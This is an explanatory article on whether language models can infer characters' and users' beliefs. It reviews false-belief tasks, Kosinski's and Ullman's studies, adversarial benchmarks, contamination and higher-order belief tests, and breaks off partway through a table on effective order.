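# Can language models tell what other people are thinking, and where in the model does it happen?

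## What does it mean to infer someone's thoughts from text, and how is it tested?

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want, intend or otherwise have in mind, and to predict their behaviour from it. Psychologists have studied it in apes and children since the late 1970s. Researchers have recently given the same kinds of test to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They give a model a short story and ask what a character believes, or give it a conversation and ask it to guess what the person typing has in mind. Other researchers look inside the models for the parts that produce those answers.

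The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, so they must be inferred, and because the inferred states can be used to predict what another creature will do. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff thought she had understood what the actor wanted, but they conceded that this experiment could not rule out that she was completing a familiar sequence of events by association, or picking what she would have done in the actor's place. Association is an even stronger concern with language models, because their training text contains far more stories about people than any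 chimpanzee has watched.

### The Sally-Anne task

The usual test is a false-belief task, a story about a character with a mistaken belief, followed by a question whose correct answer depends on that belief rather than on reality. The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the format in 1983. In *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985), Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith staged it with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see Anne move the marble.

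The experimenter also asks the child where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning. These control questions check that the child has followed the story, since a wrong answer about Sally could otherwise come from poor memory. All 61 children in the 1985 experiment answered both control questions correctly. On the question about Sally's belief, 23 of 27 typically developing preschoolers and 12 of 14 children with Down's syndrome answered correctly, while 16 of 20 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was.

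The correct answer has to differ from the marble's real location because, if Sally knows where the marble is, a child can answer correctly by pointing at it without considering what she believes. But a child can also pass a false-belief story by always naming the first location, which is the basket. The test therefore needs a matching true-belief story, in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, everything else remains the same, and the right answer is the box.

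| How the answer comes about | Sally was away (correct: basket) | Sally watched (correct: box) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the marble's present place | box, wrong | box, right |
| Name the marble's first place | basket, right | basket, wrong |
| Follow what Sally saw | basket, right | box, right |

A solver has to keep track of Sally to pass both the false-belief task and its true-belief control. In *True or False*, Fabricius, Boyer and colleagues tested 188 children and found that three-year-olds passed true-belief tasks, four- and five-year-olds tended to fail them, and older children passed again. They suggest that children go through a stage of reasoning from what a person can see before they understand beliefs. Other psychologists think the question is so easy that it confuses children who expect it to have a point. On either explanation, passing the false-belief version alone is weaker evidence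 of understanding beliefs than it looks, for a child or a machine.

Children usually begin to pass false-belief tests at around four. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) pooled 178 studies and found that children do worse than chance up to 41 months, reach 50% at 44 months, and do better than chance from 48 months. It made no difference whether the character was a doll, a real person or a figure on video. A 2007 eye-tracking study had suggested that two-year-olds understand false beliefs, but *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021) failed to reproduce the result, which leaves the question about infants open. In a 2018 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe points out that nine-year-olds are still learning about irony and negligence. Saying that a model "has the theory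 of mind of a six-year-old" therefore describes little more than its score on one type of task.

Another common version is the unexpected-contents task. *Growing out of your own mind* (Sobel, 2023) describes a child who discovers that a crayon box holds birthday candles and then has to say what someone who has not looked inside will think it holds. Researchers like to use this format with language models because it fits into a few sentences.

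Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. A higher-order belief is a belief about someone's belief. Its order is the number of people in the chain, so "Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is in the box" is second-order. In a second-order version of the Sally-Anne story, Sally peeps through the keyhole while Anne moves the marble. Sally knows the marble is in the box, but Anne, who didn't notice her, thinks Sally thinks it is in the basket. Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four levels are enough to make humans uncomfortable.

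All these stories also require memory and attention, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show a failure to understand minds. The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* recounts that Debbie Zaitchik addressed this problem in 1990 with a similarly difficult story about an outdated photograph instead of an outdated belief.

### Characters, real people and users

Much of the research on language models concerns characters like Sally. The results may not carry over to real people, or to the user typing to the model, because what makes an answer correct is different in each case.

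A fictional character such as Sally has no beliefs beyond those the text implies, so researchers can write the answer key in advance and mark thousands of replies automatically. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) explain in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that a score against that key can still overstate or understate a model's ability. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom without Anne knowing. A model that answers "kitchen" when asked where Anne thinks the fork is may have kept track of her belief, or it may give that answer only because forks and kitchens often occur together in text. The test item may also have been in the training data.

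Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. In one altered story, a transparent plastic bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". A model that predicts the character will believe the bag contains chocolate may have made a mistake about how people form beliefs, or it may have missed that she can see through the plastic. Human participants also do worse on such alterations, though not as badly as the models tested by then. Putting a scene into words affects how it is interpreted, too. Someone watching the scene acted out assumes that the character cannot taste what is inside a closed bag, but when the text states this, a reader may conclude that the label is her only evidence of what the bag contains.

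A real person has thoughts that no text contains. When someone pastes in a friend's message and asks whether the friend is annoyed, only the friend can report the answer, and the friend may be unsure or prefer not to say. What the friend does next is only a weak check, because very different thoughts can lead to the same action.

The model's own user is also a real person, but the model's replies help cause the user's thoughts. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, collected data on this case from 1,058 participants, who worked on everyday tasks of their own choosing with one of 20 models and attached private notes to the messages as they went. The notes record user thoughts, which are users' own reports of why they sent a message (reasons) and how they received the reply (reactions). In one example, a user asks a generic question about preparing for a trip. The notes show that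 the user is an anxious, inexperienced international traveller who finds the model's checklist generic and is annoyed that it overlooks the conference the trip is for. The user's next message only asks for a structured breakdown, and the dissatisfaction never appears in the conversation.

Self-report is probably the best evidence available here, but people who expect to write down their thoughts may form tidier ones, and they can report only what they are aware of. Jin and colleagues therefore call their data "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred". The form also asked for reactions in terms of where and why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied, which encourages users to judge the reply and may crowd out other thoughts. A more basic difficulty is that several reasons usually fit the same conversation, whereas a well-made Sally-Anne story has one right answer. A model can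 make a sensible guess that the user's note contradicts, so a perfect score may be out of reach for any guesser, human or machine.

### Correct answers and causal models of minds

Even if a language model answered every one of these questions correctly, researchers would still disagree over whether it had a theory of mind. Hu and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two uses of the phrase. Some researchers mean that a model that reads about an action infers the same mental state as people do, while others mean that it gets from the action to the mental state by the same computation. Hu and colleagues compare this to multiplication, where someone can look up the right answers in a long enough table of products without having learned to multiply.

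A stricter version of the second use requires a particular kind of computation, a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Someone with this model can predict that Sally will go to the basket because she wants the marble and believes it is there. They can also work backwards, inferring what she believes from seeing her go to the basket.

Most studies that support theory of mind in language models show that the models' answers match people's, while most studies that find against it use altered stories to argue that the models reach their answers by a different method. Both can be correct. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) restates a dilemma from the psychologist Michal Kosinski: either the tests are valid and the models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests. A thought experiment by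 Hu and colleagues weakens this dilemma. They imagine a robot whose only rule is to raise an arm to its forehead whenever its sensors pick up a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own forehead. But we wouldn't conclude that the robot recognises itself, or that the test is useless with children.

*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests for a causal model of minds by requiring three properties. A language model's predictions should systematically combine a character's beliefs and desires with the time or effort an action takes (coherence), carry over to situations that differ only on the surface (abstractness), and agree with the mental states it infers from actions (consistency). In one setting, a character chooses between a box of fruit close by and a basket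 about 50 steps away. In the other, the choice is between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Every case in one setting has a counterpart in the other, so a solver with a general model of minds should give matching answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, came closest to the human-like pattern within each setting, but its predictions in the two correlated at only 0.48. Part of that mismatch may arise because an 85-minute wait and a 50-step walk may not be equally off-putting, rather than because GPT-4o lacks a general model of minds.

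*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) approaches the same question differently, by having models act on what others know instead of describing it. The distinction matters in new situations, though it may not matter to someone who only needs correct answers about familiar ones. Premack and Woodruff had already argued that associations are enough for highly familiar situations but that new ones require a theory.

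### The parts of a language model

It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it recalled them or worked them out, which is one reason to look inside the model. For example, a model might read the Sally-Anne story and then have to supply the next word of the sentence "Sally will look for the marble in the".

The model handles text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Common words usually get one token each, while rarer words are split into several. For example, a typical tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). For each token the model looks up a list of numbers that it learned in training.

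This list is the starting point of the residual stream, the list of numbers at each word position that every layer reads and adds to. A layer is one stage of processing. A small model has about a dozen layers, and a large one has a hundred or more. At the word "marble", the list starts with information about the word alone. In later layers, it can also include context, such as whose marble it is.

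Attention heads, which are components of each layer, copy information from one position in the text to another. At the final "the", each head assigns the words so far weights that add up to one and combines information from them in those proportions. A head that gives most of its weight to "basket" copies information about the basket to the position where the model predicts the answer. The rest of the layer, the feed-forward part, processes each position separately. In models such as GPT-2, LLaMA and Qwen, heads can't use information from later words, so what the model computes at "basket" in the opening sentence can't reflect Anne's later move. The model has to combine information about the basket and the move at a later position.

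A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay the same whatever text it reads. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that the model computes while processing a particular text. Changing the story so that Sally stays in the room therefore changes the activations.

After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts these logits into probabilities for the next token by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. For example, if "basket" had a logit of 12 and "box" a logit of 10, "basket" would be e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "box". The difference between the two logits measures how strongly the model favours Sally's belief over the marble's real location, and researchers can track how it changes when they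 replace or remove activations inside the model.

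## How well do models do on stories about what a character believes?

The best-known test of language models on false beliefs is a set of 40 tasks from Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023; final version in PNAS, 2024). Kosinski gave the tasks to eleven models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about the level of six-year-old children. Other researchers soon altered the stories slightly and got much worse answers. Researchers have since disagreed about which result is more informative.

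### Kosinski's 40 tasks

Half of the tasks use the unexpected-contents format and half use the Sally-Anne format. In one unexpected-contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label and doesn't look inside. The model then has to continue one of two sentences. In one, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, so the right next word is "popcorn". In the other, she phones a friend to say what she has found, so the right word is "chocolate".

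Each task also has three true-belief controls. In the controls for the bag story, Sam looks into the bag before reading the label, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag really contains and she believes it. Kosinski then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, which made eight stories with two questions each. A model solved the task only if it answered all 16 questions correctly.

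Under this strict rule, a model that guessed between the two words would solve one task in 65,536. A model with a 95% chance of getting each question right would solve only about 44% of the tasks, if its errors were independent. Scores from studies that use different scoring rules are therefore hard to compare. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* reported in 2022 that GPT-3 reached about 74.5% accuracy on false-belief stories, compared with 82.7% for people, but it scored each answer separately. Under Kosinski's rule, the GPT-3 version from November 2022 solved 20% of the tasks.

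GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the Sally-Anne tasks, for 75% overall. ChatGPT-3.5, from March 2023, solved 20% overall, and the smaller and older models solved none. Kosinski took the children's averages for his comparison from the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues. Researchers don't usually score children this strictly, so the comparison is unfair to GPT-4 in that respect, but it covers only one type of task.

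The true-belief controls made a large difference to the results. In an early version of the study, which didn't have them, the November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 90% of the tasks. That fell to 60% when Kosinski revised the stories after reviewers' comments, and to 20% when he added the controls. Much of GPT-3's early success had come from predicting that characters would be wrong. GPT-4 fell from 95% to 75% over the same changes.

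Kosinski also fed GPT-4 two of the stories one sentence at a time and measured how its predictions changed. After reading that the bag was full of popcorn, GPT-4 predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. The probability of "chocolate" rose when the story mentioned the false label, and became nearly certain when the story made clear that Sam didn't look inside. In the other story, GPT-4 kept predicting that John would look for the cat in the basket where he had left it, even after Mark moved it to a box, while also correctly predicting the cat's real location.

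These results rule out the simplest shortcuts, such as always naming the label, but not all shortcuts. A solver could pass all eight versions of the popcorn story with the rule "name the contents if the character has looked inside or heard about them, and otherwise name the label". It is debatable whether this rule is an alternative to understanding beliefs or a small part of it. In their PNAS letter *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked for further tests to rule out explanations such as associative learning. They pointed out that researchers on animal minds build their case gradually, from many experiments that each exclude a different explanation.

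### A wider set of tests, and the faux pas result

Psychologists test more than false belief. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used five tests, covering false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and "strange stories" that involve things like misdirection. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, a model from Meta, each took every test 15 times, in separate chats. About 50 people took each test. Including the follow-up experiments, 1,907 people took part.

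GPT-4, GPT-3.5, LLaMA2-70B and the human participants all scored near the maximum on the false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, and LLaMA2-70B did worse than people on all three. On the faux pas stories, LLaMA2-70B was nearly perfect and did better than people, GPT-4 scored well below people, and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong.

A faux pas is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know something. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. A model is scored as correct only if it answers "no" when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but it usually replied that it was unclear whether Lisa knew. The GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only 2 of 349 responses.

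GPT-4 was technically right, because the story doesn't establish what Lisa knew. Strachan and colleagues therefore asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 got every story right. It had already been able to make the inference but hadn't committed to it. Strachan and colleagues think this caution may come from training intended to stop the model from making things up.

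LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score came from a bias toward answering that the speaker didn't know. That is always the right answer in the standard test, so a model can pass by assuming ignorance every time. Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, suggested that they did, or gave no clue. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to fit each version. LLaMA2-70B didn't distinguish the version that implied knowledge from the one without a clue, and in every version it claimed that somebody had said something they shouldn't have.

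On the standard faux pas test, the weakest model came first and the strongest scored below people, and both results were misleading. This is a good reason to distrust any single score in this field, whether high or low.

### Ullman's alterations

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) responded to the early version of Kosinski's study by changing small details in two of its stories so that the character should no longer have the false belief. He tested GPT-3.5, the model that performed best in that version of the study. Kosinski's later paper lists this model as the November 2022 version of GPT-3.

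In the original popcorn story, Sam can't see into the bag. When asked to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. Ullman then changed the story to say that the bag is made of transparent plastic and that one can see what is inside. Sam still reads the label, but now she can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%.

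GPT-3.5 did better at completing a different sentence about the same bag, in which Sam is delighted with her find because she loves eating something. It gave "popcorn" a probability of 58% and "chocolate" 36%. Ullman originally reported a failure here too, but later traced it to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag", which made "chocolate" the more likely word. An answer that depends on an extra space is weak evidence that the model had worked out what Sam could see, or that it makes any consistent mistake about her.

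The other alterations produced similar errors. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer when the model completed a sentence about what the character believes or thinks.

| Change to the story | Why the old answer is now wrong | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam can see the popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | The label means nothing to her | 98% |
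| A friend told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | She knows about the popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | She knows about the popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | John can see the cat when he returns | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John can see the cat | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John knows about the move | 97% |
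| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark knows where he put it | 99% |

Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than a high average. A machine could answer 100 easy multiplication questions correctly, fail completely on 213 times 261, and still average above 99%. Such a machine has probably just memorised a table of products.

Kosinski replies that eight failures on variants of two stories can't show what share of stories a model gets wrong. He also thinks a model may fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. He compares this to an old intelligence test on which poor children failed an item because they had never heard of a regatta.

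I think they are partly answering different questions, and both arguments have some force.

A model's average score is the better guide to how often it will be right about ordinary stories. Its failures are more useful for judging whether it has a general method that carries over to new stories, provided they really are mistakes about what a character believes.

### Stories selected to be hard

Melanie Sclar and colleagues automated the search for such failures in 2025. Their program, ExploreToM, builds stories from a fixed set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone something in private. It records who witnessed each action, so it can work out the right answer to questions about any character's beliefs. Each story can continue in many ways, so ExploreToM uses a search method called A* to look for stories that a given model is likely to get wrong. A language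 model then turns the list of actions into ordinary prose. On the resulting stories, accuracy was as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B.

These scores are worst cases rather than averages, because the search selects for questions that models get wrong. Suppose a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly. If researchers retest it on only the 100 it got wrong, it will score close to 0%. ExploreToM's search is more sophisticated, but it lowers scores in a similar way. A score of 0% is itself a sign of selection, since a model that guessed between two locations would get about half of the questions right.

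ExploreToM shows that a program can find large numbers of stories that are hard for these models. That matters to anyone who needs a model to be reliable in unusual situations. But the 9% is not an estimate of how often GPT-4o would misjudge a character in a story written for another purpose. To estimate that, researchers would need a random sample of such stories and people's scores on the same stories.

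### What a wrong answer measures

Ullman assumed that his alterations wouldn't matter to people. Strachan and colleagues tested this assumption with 757 participants. The GPT models did poorly on the altered stories, as Ullman had found, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Nobody concludes from this that adults lack a theory of mind. They may have read quickly, recognised the kind of story and given the usual answer. A model's mistakes could have a similar cause.

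Some of the wording may also mislead a careful reader. Several of the altered cat stories keep a sentence from the original saying that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. This is still true when the containers are transparent, but it is odd to mention if he can now see the cat, and a reader could take it as a hint that he is mistaken. In the story about Mark, the sentence says that Mark doesn't know either, although he moved the cat himself. But Ullman found that GPT-3.5 still failed the transparent version when he added that John looks carefully around the room, so the wording can't explain every failure.

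In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tested the idea that models lack some common sense. They made small changes to the transparent-container story, each aimed at one possible reason for the failure. Models often did poorly because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared when the story spelled this out. A model that then answers correctly can evidently infer what Sam believes once told what Sam recognises.

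That step is still part of understanding people in practice, since beliefs usually come from what someone sees or hears. A model that needs the step spelled out will make mistakes about real people. The finding mainly affects how we explain these mistakes. It suggests that better general knowledge would fix many of them, without any change to how the model handles beliefs.

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, accept much of this criticism. They argue that adversarial stories, which researchers write or select to make a model fail, can make a test measure general reasoning more and theory of mind less. With easy stories, a machine can pass without the ability that the test is meant to detect, as their example of a robot in the mirror test illustrates.

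Psychologists disagree about how people work out what others are thinking, so it is also unclear what a language model would have to do to reach its answers the same way. Some think we use a causal model of minds, some think we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and some think we read mental states fairly directly from visible cues. A language model could differ from one of these accounts and still match another.

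### Have the models seen the tests before?

A model's training data may include the test stories or discussions of them, a problem researchers call contamination. It is serious for theory-of-mind tests because the classic stories are decades old and appear in many textbooks and articles.

As a precaution, Kosinski had new stories written in August 2021 by a research assistant who didn't know what the study was about. The models' training data dated from before September 2021. Strachan and colleagues took most of their tests from published sources, and Keller and Eisenmann note that critics have questioned the results for that reason. But Strachan and colleagues also wrote new items for each published test, with the same logic and different content, and GPT-4 did about as well on them, so it is unlikely to have been only reproducing answers it had memorised word for word.

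Changing the names and objects in a test story is less useful if the model has learned the general pattern of such stories. Kosinski accepts that his models had seen similar stories, and he considers this central to his argument. He thinks theory of mind may emerge in models because they train on text full of people with differing beliefs, including false-belief stories, and he notes that children also seem to learn from such stories. It is hard to tell whether a model has learned something general from these stories or only what they usually look like.

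*ToMBench* (2024) is a large test written from scratch to reduce this problem, and it covers a range of tasks and abilities. GPT-4 averaged 75.3% across the abilities, compared with 86.1% for people, but one version of GPT-4 outscored people on the false-belief stories. This may be because the models' training data included more examples of false-belief stories, the most famous task, or because these stories are easier for a program that doesn't get tired or distracted.

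Any test loses value once it is public. A company can keep updating a model with new test items, so that its scores improve while its way of reaching answers stays the same. Hu and colleagues call this "training away". For this reason, Ullman chose not to publish a program for generating variations, and he apologised in a footnote for probably making future researchers' work harder with the eight he did publish in 2023. A current model that passes those eight may now work out what Sam can see, or its training data may have included the story about the transparent bag.

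### Which tests are now solved?

The leading models have solved the plain Sally-Anne task. Models from 2023 already scored as high on it as people, so it can no longer be used to tell a strong model from a stronger one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, also answers a harder version with four containers almost perfectly. Kosinski's own results stop at GPT-4, but a model that can solve the four-container version would probably solve most of his 40 tasks too. Stronger models than GPT-5 have come out since, so the low scores of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B on altered and selected stories are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

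In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott (2026) tested 41 smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only 34% changed their answers depending on what the story implied the character knew. People were more sensitive to this than the models were, and no model fully accounted for the pattern in people's answers.

Trott also found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief when the text reads "John thinks" than when it reads "John looks in the". One explanation is that English speakers often use "thinks" for beliefs that turn out to be wrong. The size of this effect in people was well within the range Trott found in models, so people could in principle learn the bias from language alone. People's greater sensitivity to what a character knows seems to require more than language.

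### The curse of knowledge

People find false-belief stories harder when they know where the object really is, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Knowing the true location makes them think the character is more likely to look there, even though the character has no way of knowing it. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested whether models have the same bias in a paper for *ToM4AI 2026*, workshop proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026).

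The experiment repeats one that the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Alice puts her violin in a blue container, the leftmost of four, and goes outside. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers so that the red one is where the blue one was. The model has to estimate the probability that Alice will look first in each container. In one version, the model is told only that the violin is now in another container. In the second, it is told that the violin is in the red container, and in the third, that the violin is in the purple one, which is in a different position. Alice's belief is the same in all three versions, so any change in the answer must come from what the model was told about where the violin is now.

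In the 2007 study, adults put the chance that Alice would look in the blue container at between 59% and 71%. Knowing the true location raised their estimate for that location by 11 percentage points, and by a further 15 when Alice might plausibly look there. GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every version and showed no bias.

The older models made different mistakes from people. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12% to 35%, and tended to answer where the violin could be instead of where Alice would look. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43% when the story didn't say where the violin was and about 77% when it did, so the extra information improved its answers. Some of GPT-4o's errors came from assuming that Alice would return to the same position in the room, whichever container was now there.

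Strachan and colleagues had suggested that models might escape this bias because, unlike people, they may have no view of the world to set aside when taking Alice's. If that is right, a perfect score on false-belief stories is less impressive in a model than in a child, because the model doesn't face the part that children find hard.

Yongsatianchot concludes that GPT-5 may misjudge real people if it expects them to be perfectly rational. To test this, he asked the models to predict how an average person would answer the question about Alice. GPT-5 predicted 80% to 85% for the blue container, closer to the human figures but still too high. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-5 was wrong about Alice herself, because the human figures are people's guesses about a fictional character. Nobody measured where people actually look for a violin after someone has rearranged the containers.

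The reasoning GPT-5 wrote before making these predictions is also relevant to contamination. In 46% to 62% of cases, it included research findings, such as that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Those findings usually come from simpler experiments with two containers. GPT-5 had evidently recognised the type of experiment, and it relied on training text about similar ones.

### Beliefs that change over time

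Most false-belief stories test what a character believes at a single moment. In real conversations people change their minds, and it can be important to remember what they thought before. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) introduces a test of this called DToM-Track. In one of its conversations, Alex wants to book a restaurant table and assumes that same-day booking is possible, until the manager tells him he must book 24 hours ahead. The model must say what Alex believes now, what he believed before, and when he changed his mind.

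Six models answered 5,794 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing would give 25%. On average, they were right 63.9% of the time about a person's current belief and 67.5% of the time about when it had changed, but only 27.7% of the time about the earlier belief. The best model on the earlier belief, LLaMA 3.3-70B, scored 40.9%. LLaMA 3.1-8B scored 12.1%, well below chance, so it must have favoured a wrong option. That option was probably the newer belief, which is one of the choices in the example that Nguyen and colleagues give.

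Nguyen and colleagues compare this to recency bias in human memory, in which recent information crowds out what came before. The comparison is plausible, but they had no human participants, so we don't know how well people would do on the same questions. Language models also wrote the conversations and checked the answer key, so some questions may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct. The gap between current and earlier beliefs is large and appears in all six models, so it is probably real for small or fairly old models like these. We don't know whether it persists in the strongest systems of 2026, which were not tested.

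### Games against an opponent

Some researchers use games instead of stories to test whether a model can anticipate an opponent. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from the DeepSeek, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini families in two games. Players in these games need theory of mind, also called mentalization, to choose their moves.

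In the inspection game, the player is an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program that adapted to the player's expectations, so a player could do well only by anticipating how it would react. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek earned far less, and DeepSeek shirked in almost every round. Both did much better when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before choosing, and GPT-4.1 then matched people. The models could evidently make better predictions than they had been using.

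The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs at three levels of sophistication. The simplest did not model the player, while the most sophisticated tried to anticipate the player's predictions. People did slightly worse as the programs became more sophisticated. GPT-5 did better and beat the human average overall.

These games avoid some of the problems with stories, because a model can't pass by recognising the popcorn bag and its score depends on what it does over many rounds. But the opponents were programs that followed fixed rules, so a player could win by spotting patterns in their moves without thinking about minds. People also had only three or four seconds for each choice, while GPT-5 could reason at length before it answered. And the 2,099 runs are not comparable to 2,099 people, because copies of the same model with the same prompt behave much alike. The result is good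 evidence that GPT-5 can adapt to a strategic opponent at least as well as people under time pressure, but weaker evidence about how it would judge what Sam, Alice or a real person believes.

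## Can models follow what one person thinks another person thinks?

In most of the stories so far, the model has to work out what a character believes about an object. People also form beliefs about each other's beliefs, for example when they keep a secret or plan a surprise party. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result on questions about such beliefs. GPT-4 judged 89% of statements about nested mental states correctly, and adults judged 90% correctly.

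The test by Street and colleagues has seven stories of about 200 words, on subjects such as workplace rivalry and infidelity. Each story comes with ten true-or-false statements about what the characters think, want or feel about one another, and ten about plain facts. The researchers collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom judged a single statement. On the most deeply nested statements, GPT-4 scored 93% and people 82%. On statements nested one level less deeply, people scored 98% and GPT-4 82%. Flan-PaLM, a Google model, averaged 84%, while GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing.

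Street and colleagues scored people by the majority's answer to each statement, so the human score of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of people were right. If 60% of people were right about every statement, the majority would score 100%. Each level has only 14 statements, which the models and people judged under four conditions. At the top level, GPT-4 got 52 of 56 answers right and people got 46, a difference that Street and colleagues found was not significant. In their 2024 preprint, they credited the best models with "a generalised capacity for ToM". In the published version, they dropped that phrase from the abstract and called for more varied tests in the discussion.

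GPT-4 had done much worse on an earlier test. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a program to generate stories about five people who move objects between containers and sometimes lie about where the objects are. The questions range from where an object really is to fourth-order beliefs. GPT-4 got about 59% right. *HI-TOM* also applied a stricter rule that counts an answer only if the model has also answered all the lower-order questions about the same story correctly. Under that rule, scores fell from nearly perfect on questions about reality to nearly zero on fourth-order questions.

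### Shortcuts through a long question

Psychologists had already found that people can answer some nested questions correctly without working through every level. *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?* (Wilson, Hruby and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a true-or-false question with nine levels of nesting. There are 16 ways to shorten the question by starting from one end and stopping early, and 14 give the same answer as the full question, so someone who gives up after two or three steps will usually be marked correct.

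Wilson and colleagues then wrote new stories in which most of these shortcuts lead to a wrong answer. In one, participants had to work out where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks a drawing is. Accuracy on fifth-order questions was 80% with the old stories but 17% with the new ones, close to the 14% expected from random guessing, even though the story stayed on the screen. Accuracy reached 45% in a second experiment, which offered encouragement, a £10 bonus for a perfect score, and simpler questions leading up to the hard one.

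Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, were more optimistic about people. Their participants did better than chance at all seven levels of nesting, while GPT-3 matched them up to the fourth level, then fell behind. But they reused stories and questions from a 2015 study, and Wilson and colleagues had found shortcuts or similar flaws in more than half of the questions they examined from that study and another. Jones and colleagues checked that people weren't simply comparing the two answer options, but this doesn't show that people followed the whole chain.

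### Effective order

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to tests of language models, that naming more people doesn't necessarily make a question harder. If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch together as someone puts a cake in a box, a reader needs only that event to answer "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?"

You and colleagues measure this by building up the question one person at a time. For "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?", they first find the latest event that settles what Amy thinks. Then they find the latest event that settles what Amy thinks Ben thinks. The effective order, r, is the number of different events they end up with:

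r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}| ≤ k

Here k is the number of people in the chain, s₁ is the event that settles the first person's belief, s₂ is the event that settles what the first person thinks the second person thinks, and so on. The vertical bars mean the number of distinct events. A question has full effective order when r equals k.

In the three stories below, Amy and Ben have both seen the cake in the fridge, and each knows that the other has seen it.

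| What happens next | What settles Amy's belief | What settles Amy's belief about Ben's belief | Effective order | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy and Ben watch Carol move the cake to the box | the move | the move | 1 | box |
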